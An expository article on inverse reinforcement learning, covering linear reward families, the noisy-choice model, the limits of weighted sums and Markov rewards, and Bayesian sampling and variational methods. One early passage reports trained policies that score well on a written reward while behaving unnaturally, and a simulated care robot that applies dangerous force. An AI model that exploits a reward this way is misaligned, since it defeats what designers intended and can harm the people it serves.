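# Modelling uncertainty about human reward functions with parametric families

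## Why a hidden reward function is narrowed to a family

A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for whatever is better for a particular person. Engineers use reward functions to steer artificial agents, such as robot arms and driving software, by having an algorithm search for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. When the agent serves a person, its reward function should capture what that person wants, but nobody has written that function down. A common response is to assume that the hidden function belongs to a parametric family, a set of candidate functions that differ only in the values of a few numbers, and to keep a probability distribution over those numbers. The distribution starts broad and narrows as evidence about the person arrives.

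### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. For a robot that clears a dinner table, the state records where the robot and the dishes are, and an action might be to grip a glass or carry a stack of plates to the sink. A policy specifies the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A trajectory is one complete run, from the laid table to the bare one.

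Reward arrives at every step, and most work adds it up with discounting: reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as reward now. Discounting keeps the total finite when a run has no fixed end. The value of a policy π is the discounted total that it earns on average,

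V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Reinforcement learning is the general name for algorithms that look for such a policy by trial and error. They need somebody to supply the reward function first.

### Why designers infer rewards

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to show how hard it is to specify a reward function. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, avoids changing lanes too often, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. These considerations are easy to list, but a reward function also needs a weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could set the weights with confidence. They wrote that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward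 by hand until the behaviour looks right.

Researchers still often design reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight driving publications whose researchers explained how they chose their rewards. In all eight cases, the researchers wrote a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms until the trained policy satisfied them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe trial and error as common even among experts.

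Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-writing methods on simulated robots, reports that they too mostly write weighted sums and then adjust the coefficients. The same tests show that a policy can score well on a written reward and still behave badly. On a benchmark where a humanoid figure has to walk and crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, but scripted policies that hop while facing backwards or rock in place also earned a comparable reward. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

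Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. An agent could instead copy the behaviour directly, but a copied policy fits only the circumstances it came from. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in how noisy the environment is can make the copied policy useless, whereas the reward function still applies and an algorithm can compute a new policy from it.

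In 1964, before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning, Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal control policies. Economists studied related problems in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms and represented the reward as a weighted sum for problems with too many states to list. Abbeel and Ng then aimed to perform about as well as the expert rather than recover the expert's reward, and showed that this was possible without finding the true weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best guess with a probability distribution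 over reward functions.

### Too many rewards fit

Even unlimited observations of a person's behaviour do not determine their reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. The simplest of these functions gives every state the same reward, which makes every action optimal, including whatever the person did. Another, which Cao and colleagues describe, gives positive reward to the action the person took in each state and zero to every other action. It fits any consistent habit, including a habit of dropping glasses.

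Ruling out absurd reward functions often leaves several sensible ones. In a four-state example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next step leads at random to that same state or to one of two others. A high reward at any one of these three states would reasonably explain the expert's behaviour.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains. They assumed an agent that gets a small bonus for unpredictability, and so takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Pick any function v that attaches a number to each state. Then the reward

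R(s, a) = κ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where κ is the size of the bonus and s′ is the next state, makes the observed policy π optimal and makes v(s) the value of being in state s. Every choice of v yields one such reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 entries. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to one, and the other 100 stay free however long anyone watches. What the behaviour cannot separate is reward now from reward later.

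All these functions lead to the same behaviour while the surroundings stay the same, so the choice between them matters only when the surroundings change. An unrestricted reward function can assign any value to states that nobody visited. For example, if a robot infers that the reward is for "the exact actions this person took on Tuesday", that reward gives it no guidance when there are candles on the table on Wednesday.

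Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing behaviour that optimises it under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. A designer can seldom arrange this for a real person. The alternative is to rule out most candidate rewards in advance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues generally that, where there is prior information about the true reward, it makes sense to consider only the functions compatible with it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies two such restrictions to rewards that vary over time: sparsity (the reward changes only rarely) and low rank (a few patterns generate the whole table of rewards). A more common restriction is to list beforehand the things that the reward may depend on.

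### Features, weights and four ways to clear a table

A feature, written φ, is a measurable property of a state, an action or a trajectory, such as whether a car has just collided with another or is driving in the middle lane. The designer picks k features and supposes that

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w · φ(s).

The list w = (w₁, …, wₖ), called the weight vector, sets how much each feature counts and in which direction. Holding the features fixed and letting the weights vary gives the linear family. The wider term "parametric family" covers any set of reward functions indexed by a finite list of numbers, including those produced by varying the connection strengths in a neural network of fixed design. The linear family is restrictive because a weighted sum describes a person fairly only if the way that person trades one feature against another meets certain conditions.

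Narrowing the reward to a family can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. One of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so an unrestricted reward had 16,384 unknown numbers. They divided the grid into 64 square regions with one feature for each, which left 64 unknowns, and evidence about one cell became evidence about the other 255 in its region. The number of demonstrations required for their guarantee of near-expert performance grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

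Linearity also simplifies the value of a policy. The weights are constants, so they come outside the sum and the average:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · µ(π).

The entries of the vector µ(π) are the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. They don't depend on who is judging the policy, because that person's preferences enter only through w. Each person in the family therefore values two policies equally if they have the same feature expectations.

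Suppose that the robot has four ways to clear the table, and that two features, speed and care, score each complete run. The scores are totals for the run, so discounting plays no part. The person's weights are (λ, 1 − λ), where λ is the share of the weight on speed, a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. Fixing the sum of the weights at one loses no generality here, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, as Shi and Knox note.

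| Way of clearing | Speed | Care | Value for any λ | Value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10λ | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 + λ | 6.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10λ | 5 |
| D | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 − 4.5λ | 5.25 |

A person who weighs speed and care equally is best off with B. If a fifth way turns up, the robot needs only that way's speed and care scores to value it for every possible λ. Four separate numbers for A, B, C and D would not have helped the robot value the fifth.

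The robot's uncertainty about the person is now uncertainty about λ. A prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any evidence, such as one that treats every λ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A posterior is the distribution after the evidence, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior times the probability of the evidence under each candidate weight vector. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) describes the same construction for unknown functions in general, in which the features are fixed and only the weights are random.

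### The noisy-choice model

To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs a probability that a person with given weights would do what this person did. Assuming perfect choice is risky. If someone with λ = 0.5 absent-mindedly asks for A one evening, a model without mistakes would exclude λ = 0.5 for good. Most work therefore assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability of choosing option c rises with the exponential of its value:

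P(c) = exp(β V(c)) / Σ exp(β V(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. (Notation varies. Ramachandran and Amir call this quantity α, and Arora and Doshi use β for its inverse, so that their larger β means more randomness.) At β = 0 the person picks each way of clearing the table a quarter of the time. At β = 1 and λ = 0.5 the probabilities are about 58% for B, 17% for D and 13% each for A and C. As β grows without limit, the person always picks B.

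With two options, the formula becomes a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(B rather than A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(B) − V(A)))).

At λ = 0.5 the difference is 1.5, so the person prefers B to A with probability 57% at β = 0.2, 82% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 3. A and C tie, so the person chooses each with probability 50% at any β. Because β and the weights enter only as a product, doubling every weight and halving β leaves each probability unchanged. Choices alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a person with strong preferences from a person who chooses carefully. The table example fixes the sum of the weights by convention, which removes this ambiguity.

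Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the formula also satisfies an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. B is about 4.5 times as likely as A whether or not C and D are on the list. This assumption is convenient but sometimes wrong. If a duplicate of B is added to the list, the probability that the person picks one of the two Bs rises from 58% to 73%, although nothing about the person or the table has changed.

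Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the same logistic formula is standard in training language models on people's comparisons of answers, usually with β as a fixed constant. They object that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as random noise, when many errors are systematic. For example, a doctor who clings to a first diagnosis errs in a predictable direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but a shared bias persists, so more data from biased people can increase confidence in the wrong weights. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the formula describes a failure to optimise but does not account for learning. Modelling someone who is still finding out how much a broken glass bothers them would require a β that rises over time, or a different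 model.

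## What a weighted sum of features can express

Designers choose weighted sums largely because they keep the calculations simple, but that simplicity also means they can't express some ordinary preferences, such as wanting gloves only in pairs.

### What linearity buys

Because the value of a policy is w · µ(π), two policies with similar feature expectations have similar values for everybody in the family. Abbeel and Ng turn this into a bound. If the weight vector has length at most 1, then

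|w · µ(π) − w · µ(π′)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖µ(π) − µ(π′)‖ ≤ ‖µ(π) − µ(π′)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A robot whose feature expectations lie within 0.1 of an expert's therefore does at most 0.1 worse than the expert, by the expert's own standard, whatever the weights are. This is why their algorithm does not need the true weights.

Linearity also makes it easy to value mixtures. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout, its feature expectations are the average of the two policies'. In the table-clearing example, a toss between A (speed 10, care 0) and C (speed 0, care 10) gives an average of 5 for each feature. The feature expectations that the robot can achieve therefore form a convex set, one without dents or holes. A weight vector gives a direction, and the best policy is the one whose feature expectations lie furthest in that direction.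 *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) describes the corners of the set as policies that are each optimal for some reward in the family, though other policies may be optimal for none.

Comparisons have an equally simple geometry. If a person who makes no mistakes prefers B to A, then

w · (φ(B) − φ(A)) > 0.

The weight vectors that make the left side zero form a flat plane through the origin, or a line if there are only two features. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) note in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that only the sign of the left side matters, so the answer rules out every weight vector on one side of the plane. In the table example, φ(B) − φ(A) is (−3, 6), so preferring B over A means that −3λ + 6(1 − λ) > 0, or λ < 2/3. Preferring B over C means that λ > 4/11. Together, the two answers leave λ between about 0.36 and 0.67. With more features,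 the remaining region has flat sides and is always convex, meaning that if two weight vectors fit all the answers, so does every weight vector on the line between them.

When the person sometimes errs, the sharp cut becomes a slope. Write ψ for φ(B) − φ(A). Under the logistic formula, the log-probability that the person chooses B is

log P = −log(1 + exp(−β w · ψ)).

The log-probability of an answer has second derivative −β²p(1 − p) with respect to w · ψ, where p is the probability of choosing B. This is never positive, so the log-probability is concave in w, and so is the sum over many answers. The sum therefore has no lower peaks where a hill-climbing algorithm could get stuck. If the log of the prior is also concave, so is the log of the posterior. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh et al., 2017) uses such a log-concave distribution over the weights.

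This holds only when the options being compared are fixed. Demonstrations are harder because the best way to continue after each action depends on the reward. In Ramachandran and Amir's model of demonstrations, the posterior typically has several peaks, and they consider its mean more representative than its highest point.

### Scoring steps or whole runs

A designer has to decide whether the features score single steps or whole trajectories. In a simulated ball-throwing task, Bıyık and Sadigh used the ball's maximum altitude and its final distance from the nearest basket. Maximum altitude is a property of the whole throw and can't be found by adding up the altitude at each moment. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a trajectory reward is more expressive because it need not be a sum over time steps. The geometry of comparisons stays the same,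 since it depends only on one list of feature scores for each option.

Planning becomes harder, however. With a reward for each step, an algorithm can choose the next action from the current state alone. If the reward depends on maximum altitude, the best next action may also depend on how high the ball has already been. The designer can add the highest altitude so far to the state and reward each increase in it. Without discounting, these increases add up to the maximum height gained. Adding this altitude to the state gives the algorithm more states to plan over.

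### Bounds on the weights

Because the overall scale of the weights changes no ranking, designers usually limit their size. Three common regions make different assumptions.

| Region | Rule | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unit ball | The weight vector has length at most 1 | Any feature may count for or against an option |
| Simplex | No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1 | The designer knows which direction of each feature is good |
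| Box | Each weight lies between −c and c | The limit on one weight does not depend on the others |

Bıyık and Sadigh restrict the weights to the Euclidean unit ball. Abbeel and Ng do the same in their implementation, but their theory requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1 when the features are between 0 and 1.

The table example uses the simplex, so it assumes that the person likes both speed and care. It cannot represent someone who likes it when plates break. A designer who is unsure about a feature's direction can list both the feature and its negative.

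If the weight vector is confined to a unit ball, its length can still vary, and a shorter vector means less consistent choices. Fixing β at 1 therefore also limits how consistent the person can be. If two options' feature lists are a distance of 2 apart, no one in the family picks the better option more than 88% of the time.

### Priors over the weights

The effect of a uniform prior depends on the units of the features. With λ uniform between 0 and 1, there is a 33% chance that A is the best way to clear the table. If the designer scores care out of 100 instead of 10 and keeps the same prior, that chance falls to about 5%, even though nothing about the person has changed. A uniform prior is hard to interpret unless the features are on comparable scales.

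The shape of the region matters too. A box extends further towards its corners than along its axes. With ten features, a uniform prior on the box gives a direction that weights all ten equally 100,000 times the density of one that weights only a single feature. That would be a poor prior for a person who cares about one or two things.

Ramachandran and Amir discuss priors for a separate reward in each state, but most of their reasoning carries over to weights. They suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows nothing, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most rewards are probably negligible. A Gaussian prior makes large weights rare and pulls all estimates towards zero. A Laplacian prior has a sharp peak at zero, so the most probable weight vector often has many entries of exactly zero. Designers use it when they suspect only a few of the listed features matter. Ramachandran and Amir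 also prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, although it was not described in terms of a prior.

One proposed prior for tasks with a goal is a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, because a few states should have high rewards and most should have low ones. This prior makes inference take more computation because its log is not concave, unlike those of the uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian priors. The posterior can therefore have several peaks even when all the evidence comes from comparisons.

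### When a weighted sum is faithful

Multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision theory about options that differ in several respects, gives conditions under which a sum can represent a person's preferences. The conditions are weaker for sure outcomes than for gambles.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a sum of the form v₁(x₁) + … + vₖ(xₖ) can reproduce a person's ranking of outcomes that involve no uncertainty if the person's trade-offs within any group of features do not depend on the levels of the others. The result assumes that at least three features matter to the person and that the person's preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in an outcome never cause jumps in how it ranks. With only two features, a further condition is necessary. Each vᵢ may be a curve, so the tenth minute of waiting can matter more than the first.

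A weighted sum of features can represent a person's preferences over gambles only if those preferences satisfy additive independence, a condition that Peter Fishburn analysed in 1965 and that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles in which each feature, taken separately, has the same probability distribution, even if the features occur in different combinations.

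A person can satisfy the condition for sure outcomes and fail the one for gambles. Suppose someone scores the food at a dinner as x and the company as y, and values the evening at x times y. The sum log x + log y ranks sure evenings the same way, because it rises exactly when x times y does. Now suppose this person is offered two gambles, a fair coin toss between (3, 3) and (1, 1) and another between (3, 1) and (1, 3). In both gambles, the food and the company are each equally likely to score 1 or 3, so any additive utility must rate the gambles equally. But this person expects a value of 5 from the first and only 3 from the second.

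A robot usually needs the stronger condition because its policies have uncertain results, and the value of a policy is an average over those results. Even if a weighted sum perfectly fits a person's answers about guaranteed outcomes, the robot could still be wrong about which risks the person would take.

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 comes closest to the exact requirement for w · φ. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states it for a group and its members, but features can replace the members. If there are finitely many outcomes, and a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same average for every feature, then the person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. This condition is stronger than additive independence because only the averages may matter, so any nonlinear effect must already be built into the features.

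Some preferences don't break down into features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) uses a method that assumes a weighted sum, but gives the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball and does not otherwise care about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

### A pair of gloves

Suppose that a left and a right glove together are worth 10 to somebody, and that either glove alone is worth nothing. Let one feature be 1 if the person has the left glove and 0 otherwise, and let a second feature do the same for the right glove. Since each glove alone is worth nothing, both weights must be zero, so the weighted sum for the pair is also zero rather than 10.

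Adding a constant does not help. For any weighted sum,

value(both) + value(neither) = value(left only) + value(right only).

For this person the left side is 10 and the right side is 0. Their preferences fail even the condition for sure outcomes, because whether they want a right glove depends on whether there is a left one.

Without a constant, the best compromise gives each glove a weight of 3.33. The pair then scores 6.67, and no estimate is off by more than 3.33. If a robot using these weights must choose between a lone glove for certain and a 40% chance of a pair, it scores the lone glove at 3.33 and the chance at 2.67. It therefore brings one useless glove and passes up a gamble worth 4.

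Small departures from the family do less damage. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum plus an error term, their algorithm falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. This is reassuring when the error is small everywhere, but in the gloves example the error is a third of the value at stake.

Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, fixes this, because it equals 1 only when the person has both gloves. Weights of 0, 0 and 10 then fit exactly. If a single glove is worth 1, weights of 1, 1 and 8 fit. The reward is still a weighted sum, and an error-free comparison still divides the space of weights, now three-dimensional, with a plane.

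A designer who does not know which products of features matter has to include them all, which adds many weights. With k features there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten features have 45 pairwise products and need 55 weights in all. Fifty features have 1,225 pairwise products and need 1,275 weights, and products of three features would add another 19,600. Going from 50 weights to 1,275 raises the number of demonstrations that suffices for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee by a factor of about 36 at 95% confidence. A prior that concentrates most weights near zero can reduce the number of demonstrations needed in practice, provided that most of the products are irrelevant.

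### Linear in the weights

A weighted sum of features is linear in its weights, but the designer can choose features that are nonlinear. A feature can be the square of a car's speed, the logarithm of a waiting time, or a value that is 1 when a vacuum cleaner is louder than 60 decibels and 0 otherwise. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* mentions an agent that collects gold coins in a maze and whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins it has when it exits. If the run is scored as a whole, that logarithm is a single feature with a single weight.

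However, the designer has to foresee the shape of each feature. If the person minds noise only above some level, and the robot doesn't know that level, then the level is an unknown inside the feature and no weight can adjust it. The designer can instead include separate features for noise above 50, 55, 60 and 65 decibels. The weights can then form a step function that approximates the person's real tolerance, but this adds three more unknown weights. Methods that learn features from data reduce the need for such guesses.

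### Limits of adding up over time

Some preferences cannot be expressed with any choice of features if the total reward is a sum over time steps and each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. A reward of this kind is called a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks. Its main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state.

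Suppose a robot cooks on Friday and Saturday, and the person wants fish one evening and meat the other, in either order. The state records only which evening it is. Let F₁ and M₁ be the rewards for fish and meat on Friday, and F₂ and M₂ the rewards on Saturday, with any discount already included. The two good menus earn F₁ + M₂ and M₁ + F₂, and the two bad menus earn F₁ + F₂ and M₁ + M₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the good menus cannot each earn more than both bad ones. If the rewards make both good menus optimal, they make the bad ones optimal too. The same equation ruled out weights for the gloves, with the two hands in place of the two evenings.

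The failure depends on what the state contains. If the state on Saturday includes Friday's dish, a reward for serving something different solves the problem. But Abel and colleagues keep the state fixed, partly because rewards that depend on the history become harder to learn as the history grows. They show that when the state is a position on a grid, no Markov reward makes the four policies "always go left", "always go right", "always go up" and "always go down" all strictly better than the remaining policies.

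These tasks are not rare, at least in very small worlds. For each setting they tested, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. The environments usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. Fewer sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

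Some counterexamples in that work are less troubling than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that one requires a strict preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Using several rewards together also avoids the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can characterise it.

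Combining those rewards into one number brings the limits back. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person's ranking of all policies depends only on how the policies do on several separate rewards, and a single Markov reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards reproduces it too. Suppose someone judges a way of clearing the table by the worse of its average speed and average care. A and C each score 0, and a fair coin toss between them scores 5. No weighted sum can rank the toss above both A and C, because it always scores the toss halfway between them. A weighted sum also can't express strict priorities, except in degenerate cases. If a person puts care first and uses speed only to break ties, no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny loss of care, but in a weighted sum that gives speed any positive weight, a large enough gain does.

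The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that if the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to rank highest, some Markov reward always achieves this. They focus on the full ranking because algorithms seldom find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

A similar limit applies to caution about risk. A person may prefer a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, no Markov reward has totals that match such a curve applied to another reward's totals on every possible trajectory. This is because a cautious agent's next decision may depend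 on how much it has already collected. For the coin collector in the maze, a designer can avoid the problem by adding the coin count to the state and giving its logarithm as the reward at the exit.

A person may also care about what the robot could have done. Skalse and Abate give the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the robot to ever return. In any one environment, a designer can write a reward for this by listing the states from which the robot can return. But that list changes if somebody locks a door, and no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

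## From human behaviour to a distribution over weights

Once a designer has chosen the features and a prior, the robot can learn about the weights from what the person does. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, it updates the prior by Bayes' rule after each piece of behaviour.

### Learning from a comparison

In the table-clearing example, suppose the robot considers only three values of λ, the share of the person's weight that falls on speed. It starts by treating 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as equally likely, and it assumes β = 1. The person then says they prefer B to A. B is worth 6 + λ and A is worth 10λ, so B's value minus A's is 6 − 9λ. The logistic formula turns this difference into the probability of the person's answer.

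| λ | Prior | Value of B minus value of A | Probability of preferring B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 5.1 | 0.994 | 0.518 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.426 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | −2.1 | 0.109 | 0.057 |

The priors are equal, so the posterior is each probability in the fourth column divided by their total, 1.921. The mean of λ falls from 0.5 to 0.316. The answer makes it unlikely that the person cares mainly about speed, but it does little to distinguish λ = 0.1 from λ = 0.5, since a person with either value would usually choose B.

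A comparison between B and C does separate them. The probabilities that the person prefers B again are 0.052, 0.818 and 0.997, and if the person does, the posterior becomes 0.063, 0.806 and 0.131. The order of the two answers does not affect the posterior.

The effect of an answer depends on β. After the first answer, the probability of λ = 0.9 would have been 0.23 with β = 0.2, instead of 0.057, and about 0.001 with β = 3. The same rule applies to other evidence, such as a reward function that a designer wrote by hand, but with a different formula for the probability of that evidence.

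### Learning from a demonstration

A demonstration is a record of the states a person was in and the actions they took. The usual model applies the noisy-choice formula at every step, with the available actions as the options. The value of each option is its optimal action value Q(s, a; w), which is the expected discounted total reward, under weights w, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of a demonstration D is then

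P(D | w) = Π [ exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; w)) ],

where the product runs over the recorded steps and the sum over the actions a′ available at each step. The full probability also includes the chance of reaching each next state, but that does not depend on the weights, so it cancels when the robot rescales.

Suppose the person can begin by stacking the plates, which leaves A and B possible, or by picking up a single plate, which leaves C and D possible. At λ = 0.9 the best continuation after stacking is A, so stacking is worth 9. At λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 the best continuation is B, and stacking is worth 6.5 and 6.1. By the same reasoning, picking up a single plate is worth 3.45, 5.25 and 9 at the three values. The probability that the person stacks the plates is therefore 0.996 at λ = 0.9, 0.777 at λ = 0.5 and 0.052 at λ = 0.1. If the three values of λ have equal prior probability,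 their posterior probabilities after the person stacks the plates are 0.546, 0.426 and 0.029.

To score this one action, the robot had to find the best continuation for every candidate λ. That is easy with four ways to clear a table, but in a larger task it would have to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate reward. Comparing complete runs avoids this planning, because the value of a run is w · φ.

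### Sampling the weights

A robot cannot check every candidate when there are many weights. Ten weights with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. The original algorithm therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by taking a random walk. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) applies it to the weights of a linear reward. Each step of the walk goes as follows.

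1. Propose a weight vector near the current one.
2. Solve the planning problem for the proposed weights to get the optimal action values.
3. Multiply the prior by the probability of the demonstrations.
4. Move to the proposed weights if this product is higher than for the current weights. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products.

Over a long walk, the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. The robot does not need to compute the rescaling constant, because it cancels in the ratio.

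Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. They also note that the planning step is often quick, because the algorithm can start from the policy it found for the previous weights. But in tasks that require a deep neural network, planning once can take hours, and the walk may need to do it thousands of times. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "completely untenable".

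### Starting from the action values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a table of optimal action values and works out which reward would produce it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This takes one step of arithmetic, because the optimal action values already contain the solution to the planning problem. The algorithm then uses the reward to evaluate the prior, with a correction for the change of variables, and the action values to evaluate the demonstrations.

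ValueWalk saves more time on larger problems. Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity between successive samples. On a grid of 9 cells, the original sampler took 0.86 seconds and ValueWalk took 0.20. On a grid of 144 cells, they took 246 seconds and 0.77 seconds, so a thousand effective samples would take about 68 hours with the original sampler and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. Some of the gain comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose longer moves that the sampler still usually accepts. This change alone cut the original sampler's time on the larger grid to 18 seconds.

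The samples also showed a connection between the cells' rewards, which a single best guess would not have shown. On the 9-cell grid, the expert always headed for the exit. The expert might have liked the exit or disliked being anywhere else. In the samples, the exit had a negative reward only when other cells did too.

ValueWalk samples a value for every state and action, so it loses the linear family's advantage of having few unknowns, and the rewards it implies will not usually be a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, keep the weighted sum and reduce the planning in another way. They calculate in advance the feature expectations of a fixed set of policies from every state. For any new weights, they approximate the optimal value by the value of the best policy in the set. This estimate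 can be too low but never too high, and it is accurate when the set includes a good policy for those weights.

### Fitting an approximate posterior

Variational methods replace the random walk with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and an algorithm adjusts its mean and spread to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. In Chan and van der Schaar's version, AVRIL, one neural network gives a mean and variance for each reward, another gives the action values, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. A single training run replaces the thousands of planning problems, and the reward does not have to be linear. However, the second network gives only one set of action values, so the method ignores most of the uncertainty about which behaviour is optimal.

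The newest of these methods, QVIRL, puts a Gaussian distribution over action values and allows them to be correlated (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state doesn't change the person's choices, so we may learn a lot from the data about the differences between the values but little about their level. QVIRL then derives a distribution over rewards, using an approximation for the maximum of several Gaussian variables.

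They tested the method on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five short demonstrations from a simulated expert. The table shows how often a cell's true reward fell inside the method's 90% interval, and how well a policy based on the mean reward performed, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an optimal policy scores 100.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
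|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, although the researchers had tuned its penalty to bring its posterior as close as possible to ValueWalk's. QVIRL came close to ValueWalk on both measures.

In simulated lunar landing and highway driving, QVIRL reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, but the others matched it once they had 15 demonstrations of landing or three of driving. QVIRL also learned from the raw screen images of two Atari games. After 20 demonstrations of each game, it averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior.

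Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for everything except the Atari games. On a graphics processor, Pong took about 90 minutes and Space Invaders about 7 hours. ValueWalk had taken 2 to 19 hours on a graphics processor for three control tasks, including lunar landing.

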